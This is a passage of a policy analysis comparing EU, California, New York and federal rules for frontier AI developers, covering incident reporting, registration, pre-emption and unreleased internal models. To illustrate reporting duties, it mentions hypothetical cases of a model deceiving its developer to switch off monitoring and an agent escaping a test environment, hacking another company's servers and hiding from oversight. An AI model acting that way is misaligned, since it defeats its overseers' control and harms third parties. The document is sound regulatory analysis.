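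Others think the Commission is too gentle. Corporate Europe Observatory and Lobby Control, two groups that monitor lobbying, claimed in April 2025 that large technology companies had weakened the Code. EU officials later denied this. In November 2026, several civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including compute figures.

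## Publication, incident reports and registration in California and New York

California and New York require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. Unlike the EU, neither state requires developers to notify it before releasing a model. The two states also place no duty on the companies that supply the computers, although California came close to imposing one in 2024.

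### The customer checks that California dropped

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated both developers and compute providers. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's attorney general. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down, and would later have had to get an outside audit every year.

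The other half of the bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- establish who the customer was, how it paid and what its business purpose was
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
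- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

This was customer verification much as Egan and Heim had proposed it a year earlier, with the same limit. The clause applied when "a customer" used the cluster, so a hyperscaler training its own model would have had no customer to verify and would have owed only the developer's duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The veto also blocked the bill's customer checks, though he did not single them out.

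SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept only the duties on developers and made them lighter. It requires no shutdown capability, no annual audit and no protocol before training. The only computing cluster it mentions is CalCompute, a public cluster that a state consortium would plan if the legislature funded it.

Dropping the customer checks changed nothing for hyperscalers that train their own models, but it affected laboratories that rent computing power, because their cloud providers would have kept a second record of large training jobs for the attorney general. California now treats the two kinds of company alike only because neither has a supplier that must keep records on it.

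New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's main definitions and revenue test, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

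### Who owes which duty

Both laws put a few duties on every frontier developer and more on large ones.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | Yes |
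| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about compliance with its framework |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

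The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as deploying it, so a model without customers can still pose it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A developer can also disregard information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another foundation model.

### The framework and the transparency report

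A large developer must explain in its frontier AI framework how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the review before extensive internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

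Both laws let a company set its own thresholds for acceptable risk and choose its own safeguards, but the state can penalise it for not keeping to them. California made these commitments binding because its Legislature found that the main developers, though already publishing frameworks voluntarily, were not doing so consistently enough.

This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to make the promises vague. If a framework promises that two outside organisations will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the company violates it by releasing a model that only one has tested. A company that promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" can hardly violate anything. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", words that California's law lacks. A company that publishes one framework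 for both states would be wise to write it to meet New York's requirement.

A company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. As the laws are worded, it could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new version and justification four weeks later. An attorney general might object that the version still on the website had become misleading, but the laws would be stronger if the company had to publish the new version before acting on it.

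The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation does not count. For smaller developers the report is thin. It has to contain:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
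- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Most of this information would be on the product page anyway. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

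### Internal-use summaries and false statements

Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are the main way either state government learns about unreleased models. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the responsible office must agree to the change. Under current New York guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's guide to the RAISE Act.

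The ban on false statements extends beyond official documents. If a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company's model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, and the company's own tests have shown that it can, the company may have broken the law. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban does not require anyone to speak, however, so a company with a worrying unreleased model can stay silent about it in public.

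### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Both states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, and both define them in the same four ways:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
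4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition excludes many events that most people would call incidents. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a leading model, neither California nor New York requires a report until someone is hurt. The European Commission counts the theft itself as a serious incident. Oddly, SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

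The second kind of incident is hard to interpret. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The clause could cover only harm on that scale, since the risk has not materialised if the harm is smaller. It could also cover smaller harm from the same danger, such as three deaths in a failed attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design. The broader reading would be more useful to an emergency office, but the narrower one is closer to the wording.

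Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test environment, breaks into another company's servers and does $5 million of damage. Nobody is injured and no model weights are involved, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. On the narrow reading, the damage would have to be 200 times larger to count as the second kind. The remaining kind is deception, so the developer may have to report the incident if the agent disguised its activity to get past the developer's monitoring, unless the test was designed to elicit that behavior. If the agent escaped by a route that nobody was monitoring, the developer probably does not have to report anything.

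A narrow definition spares the offices from reports of every odd output and gives companies a fairly clear test, but it also excludes most near misses. Aviation authorities learn a lot from near misses because these happen far more often than crashes and have many of the same causes. California's law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

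The report can be short. The states' forms must ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. In the example, the company whose servers the agent broke into could report the break-in even if the developer did not. California's office must review developers' reports, but neither state's office has to review reports from the public.

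### Where New York goes further

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Charge to cover the office's costs | None | Yes, in pro rata shares |
| Public list of companies | None | Yes |
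| Power to make further reporting rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Broad |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The New York and California deadlines can be more than 12 days apart, because New York's 72 hours can start once a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start on discovery. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, engineers find logs suggesting that a model has deceived them in order to switch off its monitoring, and the company confirms this on 16 April after an investigation. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report was due at 10 a.m. on Thursday 8 April, while the company was still investigating.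 In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, which would make the report due on 1 May. Even if a court decided that discovery happened on 5 April, the company would have until 20 April.

A drawback of New York's rule is that a company three days into an investigation may have little to report and may get some of it wrong. Both states let it file an amended report, so an early mistake need not matter much. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states instead require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

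Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws. The public will instead get annual reports of anonymised, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a detailed entry describes, so the offices may publish very little detail. Both states can pass incident reports to the federal government.

### New York's register

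From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, its principal address, its offices in the state, its significant owners and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it after two years, or earlier if ownership of a model changes or any of the information materially changes.

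The Department of Financial Services also divides the cost of administering the law among the registered companies "in pro rata shares", which the statute does not define. A hyperscaler with $200 billion in revenue would pay the same as a laboratory with $1 billion if the shares were equal, but 200 times as much if they were based on revenue. Under either method, a company pays more when another stays off the register, so registered companies have a small financial reason to point out those that haven't registered.

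The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so anyone can check whether a well-known company is missing, which nobody can do in California. The list covers only companies, and the items the statute specifies for the disclosure statement do not include the name, size or existence of any particular model. This is slightly strange, because a company must file again whenever "the frontier model" changes owners, and the office may never have been told that the model exists.

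The office may be able to fill this gap itself. Under the New York State Senate's text, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which could include a list of models. The office can also adopt rules to implement the law, and it may "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency. This provision would be almost pointless if the office could consider such requirements but not impose them, though a company might argue for that reading. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to vote for a similar change there.

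### Penalties

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and only against large developers. The grounds in both are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with the company's own framework. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but neither statute sets a civil penalty for doing so.

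New York adds a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, plus any charges the company owes. The office can itself impose this penalty after notice and a hearing. A company that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000 in penalties. The attorney general might also seek the larger penalties by arguing that the statement is a "document required to be published or transmitted", and the statute allows the daily penalty to be combined with others.

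These sums are small for a hyperscaler. A company with $200 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than three minutes and $3 million in about eight. Under the EU AI Act, it could be fined several billion dollars. A lawsuit by an attorney general would bring bad publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents, which would probably worry its managers more than the penalty. But that deterrent depends on the attorney general having some reason to sue.

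### Which models each state reaches

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it covers a model that a company trains in Iowa and sells to customers in Manhattan. Where a hyperscaler trains its model will seldom decide whether the law applies, especially as New York now has a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, which Governor Hochul promotes in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

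It is harder to decide whether New York's law covers a model that stays inside the company. If the company trains the model in Iowa and only engineers in Seattle use it, the law does not apply. If an engineer in the company's New York office also uses it, coverage depends on what "operating" means, because the model's output appears on a screen in New York but the chips that compute it are in Iowa. The phrase "in whole or in part" favours coverage, and a company with many staff in New York would take a risk by assuming that the law did not cover its internal models. New York also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium that the state supports, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

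The definitions in California's SB 53 don't mention location, and nothing in the law limits its duties to people, computers or customers in California. Taken literally, the law would apply to a company in France that has never done business in California.

Courts would not apply California's law that broadly. California's courts normally presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature made this clear, and the state also needs jurisdiction over a company to sue it. The state would have a much easier case against a developer with headquarters, staff or customers in California. The law is silent on where a model runs, which helps the state in such a case because the attorney general does not have to prove where a particular model was running. This could matter for a model in a company's own data centre, since usually only the company knows where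 it runs.

### No duty to announce a training run

In both states, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but neither statute requires it to tell anyone that it has started. Every duty arises instead from the company's size, a deployment, an incident, a public statement, or an assessment of internal use.

Suppose the hyperscaler in the earlier federal example trains its model from 1 August to the end of September 2027, using 2.5 × 10^26 operations on 120,000 of its own chips, and releases it on 1 December. Under the federal rule proposed in 2024, the company would have reported its plans in April. The EU would expect a notice within two weeks of the company learning that the model would pass 10^25 operations, if it intended to sell the model there. In California and New York, the first document that must describe the model is the transparency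 report due on 1 December. Officials might hear of the model earlier if the company assessed the risks of using it internally and submitted a summary.

A large company training its first frontier model would have to publish a framework and join New York's register, and rivals might guess why. The statutes set no deadline, however, for a new developer's first framework. A hyperscaler that has trained frontier models for years has already done both, so it can start another run without any visible change.

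The vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring developers to announce a training run, because their protocol was due before training began. The sponsors of the later laws dropped that requirement and the customer checks, so neither the developer nor the owner of the data centre has to disclose a training run while it is under way.

### New York's preparations

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer New York's law. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. Hochul wants DIGIT to regulate digital safety generally, but its first task is to supervise large frontier developers.

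Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register in New York, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The statute takes effect the same day, so a company that has not registered by early December 2026 has not broken the law. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) gave an earlier date, reporting that developers would have to register "come November". The registration portal opened on 10 November.

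EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law a week after the portal opened. The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and other capital. According to The Paypers, the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could be valuable, because a financial regulator has little experience judging the quality of tests for dangerous capabilities.

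It is less clear what the state would do about a company that does not register. A spokesperson told reporters that enforcement action was possible but declined to explain how it would work. The well-known developers will probably register, since being missing from a public list would embarrass them. The requirement will be harder to enforce against a large company that trains a frontier model without publicity and does not think of itself as an AI developer.

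### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI since before New York's law existed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one broad attempt at pre-emption, which means overriding state law with federal law. President Trump then tried to act without Congress.

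On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement in which it argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information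 Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group that disputes the government's authority at each step.

The proposals in Congress would have replaced state duties with federal ones. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but let them regulate how people use them. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had federal duties much like California's, and outside audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore have cost a company $30 million, far more than under either state law.

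Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It limits the "new substantive obligations" that states can impose, including on the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Existing duties might survive because of the word "new", but the bill could still prevent DIGIT from using its rule-making power to ask for a list of models.

Trahan's November outline instead proposes floor pre-emption, in which federal law sets only a minimum. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, for instance, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force and California's 15-day deadline would not. The comparison would be harder for a state with a short deadline and a narrow definition of an incident. Its law may be more protective than the federal law in one respect and less in another, and someone would have to decide which counts. Lau and colleagues add that the revised bill would expand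 incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models, but that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### The arguments for and against pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption usually argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in March that a "growing patchwork" of state laws threatened innovation and America's lead in AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, has made a similar point about the industry's ability to compete abroad. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ.

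California's legislators apparently give this argument some weight, since SB 53 overrides rules on the same subject that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

However, the patchwork argument is a fairly weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act in particular. The two laws share their main definitions, so a company can write one framework and one transparency report for both. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York mainly adds a form, a charge and a shorter reporting deadline, and the companies concerned have revenues above $500 million.

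The argument may get stronger. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, DIGIT can write new rules, and Democrats, many of whom campaigned on technology issues, have just taken full control of six more state governments. If ten states each defined an incident differently, a company might spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to tell.

Another argument for federal supervision, unrelated to the burden on companies, is that a stolen model or an AI-assisted biological attack would be a national emergency. Federal agencies have classified intelligence and technical staff that California's emergency office lacks. The states can pass reports on to the federal government, but that takes time.

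Opponents reply that pre-emption could replace strong protections with weak ones. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, criticised the White House's framework for lacking "strong accountability for AI companies". EPIC called it "light on protection". Republicans have backed state AI laws too. Republican-led Texas passed one with support from both parties, and a federal law similar to the White House's framework could override parts of it.

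Much therefore depends on what would replace the state laws. Since the revocation of the Biden order, no federal rule has required developers to report on their models unasked. Pre-emption without a substitute would leave a hyperscaler with no general duty in the United States to publish a framework or report an incident. A federal law with duties at least as strong would avoid that gap. It could even improve on the state laws for a model that never leaves a company's data centre in Iowa, because it would apply whichever state the model was in.

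### The legal position in December 2026

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and so does a regulation that an agency makes within powers granted by Congress. A president's order cannot do this by itself, and an agency's policy statement mostly explains how the agency interprets the law. Congress has passed no statute that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but that would be true without the clause.

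The FTC's theory also fits these two laws poorly. Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, where there is already plenty of federal law. There is currently no federal scheme for reports by frontier developers that a state law could conflict with.

The Justice Department's task force could instead argue that a state law burdens commerce between states too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That law, however, regulated what people could sell in California. SB 53 would be easier to attack if California applied it to a model that a company had trained and used entirely elsewhere, so its lack of a territorial limit may be a weakness.

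Federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court victory. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices. California and New York have not weakened their laws in the same way.

Both states have also prepared for a federal law that would supplement their own. Each can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer that follows those rules then satisfies the state's requirement. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. No such federal rule exists yet, so for now an incident that qualifies in both states will require two reports.

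## Models that are trained or used inside the company but not released

A company can use a new model for months before releasing it, and some models never leave the company. Researchers call this "internal deployment", but under California and New York law, deploying a model means making it available to someone else, so "internal use" is the clearer term. A model in internal use has no customers who might notice a problem, and if it runs in the company's own data centre, no outside cloud provider has a record of it. EU law and the two states' laws cover such models only in part, and the extent of that coverage depends on phrases they leave partly undefined.

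### How companies use unreleased models

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, collects examples from companies' own documents. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in the model's training, and more staff used it over time. In May 2026 the research organisation METR reported that the best models inside the companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. These figures do not show that companies now release models sooner, because the GPT-4 figure covers a single model and METR's is an average lead.

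Companies also seem to rely heavily on AI in their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Released models presumably wrote some of that code. Google says that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, has made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

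The version of a model that staff use may differ from the one customers get. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, and these comply with any request. Companies may also let a model change their code, start training runs or direct other models. Internal use is less worrying in some ways, because employees are easier to supervise than anonymous customers and the company can cut off access quickly. But a model with these permissions can do more damage than a chatbot, and outsiders are unlikely to see the early signs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans before testing starts.

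### The duties at each stage

The table follows a model above all the compute thresholds, made by a large frontier developer with a connection to both states.

| Stage | Federal government | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Answers, if the Commerce Department asks under section 705 | Notice to the Commission, if the company plans to put the model on the EU market | Nothing specific to the model |
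| Training | As for planning | Risk assessment and mitigation, security and incident reports, if the company plans to put the model on the EU market | Compliance with the company's framework, including security of unreleased weights; incident reports; in New York, a current disclosure statement |
| Internal use | As for planning | As for training if the company plans to release the model or the use itself counts as market placement; otherwise disputed | As for training, plus a review before extensive internal use and summaries of any risk assessment |
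| Testing by outsiders | As for planning; access for officials is voluntary | As for internal use, unless the test itself puts the model on the market | As for internal use, if the testers have the model mainly to develop or evaluate it |
| Release | As for planning | All duties, including a public summary of the training data | As for internal use, plus a transparency report |

The federal column is nearly the same throughout because the reports on planned activities proposed in 2024 never became compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would help little with in-house models. It would let officials request code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that the bill's enforcement provisions apply only to models released outside the company, and that officials would first have to know which company to ask.

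Testing by outsiders can be hard to separate from release. If a specialist laboratory checks whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer has not deployed the model under either state law. But if the developer lets 200 business customers try an unfinished model on their own work, it may mainly want feedback, while the customers mainly want to get their work done. The state laws exempt access for "the primary purpose" of development or evaluation, but don't specify whose purpose counts. The EU has no exception for customer trials, and even a free trial can place a model on the market.

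### Placing a model on the EU market

A provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Examples include selling access online and offering a chatbot.

Under Recital 97 of the Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system on the market or into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. But a provider's duties for a model do not apply when it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists using a model in an essential internal process, or in one that affects people's rights in the EU, as an example of placing it on the market.

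The recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This may mean that the exception for internal processes does not cover them, or only that, once on the market, they get none of the relief given to some open-source models. The Commission's example does not distinguish between models with and without systemic risk.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts from the Act any research, testing or development activity on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

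Read literally, these exclusions clash with the duty to notify the European Commission before training ends, and with the Commission's view that the risk duties begin with the main training run. The best way to reconcile them is to consider whether the company plans to place the model on the EU market. The Commission's *General FAQ* asks for notice of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that a company with no such plan does not have to notify.

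This makes the developer's intention important, but intention is hard to check. A laboratory whose business is selling access to its models can hardly claim that it is spending $86 million on a training run with no plan to sell the result. A hyperscaler can claim this more credibly because it has many internal uses for the model. If it later decides to release the model, it presumably has to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

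### The dispute over internal use in the EU

It is still an open question whether internal use alone can bring a model under the Act. Pistillo sets out both sides and favours coverage in most cases. The argument for coverage has four steps:

1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing on the market.
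3. Under recital 97, however, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. To get useful work out of a model, a company has to give it tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system.

On this reading, almost any model that does real work for its provider's staff in the EU counts as being on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* contains a shorter version of the argument, but it is not independent support because Pistillo works at Apollo. Kwon and Casper also think the provisions point towards covering internal models, but they call the boundaries untested.

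Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have an odd result, because the Act would cover an in-house system built on a specialised model but might not cover one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model, which could do much more harm.

The narrower reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "market", since a company that keeps a model to itself has not offered it to anyone. The legislators also mentioned a provider's own use for systems but not for models, and the omission looks deliberate. Finally, if building a model into an internal tool always counted as placing it on the market, the exception for purely internal processes would cover almost nothing.

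This last objection is hard to answer for ordinary models. For models with systemic risk, supporters of coverage can reply that these should "always" be subject to the duties. But both the exception and that reply depend on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the court would have to return to the definition of placing on the market.

That definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". An EU regulation on deforestation uses the same phrase to include a trader's use of goods in its own business. If the Court of Justice read the AI Act the same way, most internal use in the EU would count as placing on the market, even without relying on recital 97. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

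The Commission's guidelines fall between the two readings. They cover internal use of a model only if the process that uses it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. The guidelines are the first place to look for what the AI Office will expect.

A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. EU chemicals law similarly distinguishes scientific research, done in small quantities under controlled conditions, from research to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but one that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not.

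The comparison with chemicals is limited because scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is. In EU data-protection law, scientific research also has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A hyperscaler could use that meaning to argue that a model that only designs better training methods is scientific research. It would have a much weaker case if the model also wrote code for the company's products.

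### Internal use in California and New York

The two states' laws are clearer than the EU's because they mention internal use explicitly. Under both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a model counts as deployed only if it is made available to a "third party". An employee using the model at work is not a third party in any ordinary sense, so internal use does not require a transparency report.

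It is less clear whether an affiliate is a third party. If a hyperscaler's laboratory is a separate subsidiary and lets the parent's search division use its model, two legal entities are involved. The company would argue that a group's own businesses are not third parties to each other. The state could reply that the legislature defined "affiliate" for the revenue test and could have excluded affiliates here, but did not. If the state is right, the laboratory has to publish a transparency report if it is a separate subsidiary, but not if it is a division of the parent company.

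A large frontier developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so the company has to choose a measure. If 40 engineers use a model to run 10,000 agents around the clock, a measure based on the number of employees would probably not count that as extensive use, but one based on computing power, or on what the model has permission to do, would.

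The company has a reason to stay vague here, as it does with the framework's other promises. New York's "in detail" requirement gives the state some grounds to object if a framework never explains when internal use becomes extensive.

The quarterly summaries raise a different problem, because they are due only for "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

### When the company has made no assessment

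Under the plain wording, a company that has not assessed the risk from internal use has nothing to summarise, so it does not have to send a summary. The three-month schedule sets how often the company sends summaries, and the wording gives little support for reading it as a separate duty to assess that risk every quarter.

The company may still have broken its framework. If it committed in the framework to an assessment before staff start using a new model and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The ban on misleading statements could also apply, for example if the company has publicly claimed to assess every model before its staff use it.

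This gives companies an incentive not to examine the risk carefully, because they have to tell the state about it if they do and may have nothing to report if they never look. The framework requirement reduces the problem, since a framework without a workable method for assessing internal use would not meet either law. But companies still decide how often to apply the method and to which models.

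Neither statute requires a company to confirm that it has no assessment to report. If a state office receives nothing, it cannot tell whether the company had no model in internal use, made no assessment or failed to send a summary. The 2024 federal proposal addressed a similar problem by requiring companies to confirm that they had nothing new to report. New York's office, unlike California's, could try to use its rule-making power to require this confirmation.

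Officials may not learn much from the summaries they receive, because neither state lists what a summary must contain, although both do so for transparency reports. Kwon and Casper note that companies do not have to send the underlying test data and that nobody independently verifies the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent clause in California's law mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not these summaries.

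The summaries can also arrive late. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 5 January 2027 and the company assesses the risk the same day. The summary is due in New York by 30 April. If the company releases the model after two months, on 5 March, it must publish the transparency report eight weeks before the summary is due. If it waits six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the state gets the summary about nine weeks before release. The model may also change a lot within a quarter, for instance if the company lets it start training runs in February. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law specifies which changes require an update before the next summary.

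### A model that only writes the company's own code

Suppose a hyperscaler trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own engineers use it, to write code for its products.

Under the Commission's test, the company can argue that this process is not essential to any service, because the code keeps running when the company switches the model off and customers would notice nothing at first. The argument is weaker if the model also repairs faults in the cloud service at night, or if the company could no longer update its products without it. A company may be close to that level of dependence if AI really writes 90% of its code.

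Under the wider reading, the model is covered once engineers in the EU use it through the company's coding tools. If all the engineers work outside the EU, the company has a good argument that it has not put anything into service in the EU. The Act also covers systems outside the EU whose output, which could include code, is used in the EU. But that clause applies to systems, and meeting it does not by itself mean the model has been placed on the market.

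In California, the company has the internal-use duties in the table but does not have to issue a transparency report. The same is true in New York if the company develops or operates the model at least partly there.

### A model inside a search engine or cloud service

If the hyperscaler sells access to the model through its cloud service, it has placed the model on the EU market and deployed it in both states. The same is true if the model writes answers in a search engine, since people who read those answers are using the model even if they do not know its name.

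The EU and the states may differ on a model that users never interact with directly. Elon Musk has written that Grok, xAI's model, will read every post and watch every video on his social network to match users with content. A hyperscaler could similarly use a model to rank search results. Ranking is essential to a search engine, so under the Commission's guidelines the model is on the market once the company offers the service in the EU. In California and New York, the company could argue that users have access to the search engine, not the model. A court might reject this, but the words "available to a third party for use" give the company some support. If the argument succeeds, the same model is on the market in the EU and in internal use in California.

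### A model that only trains a smaller one

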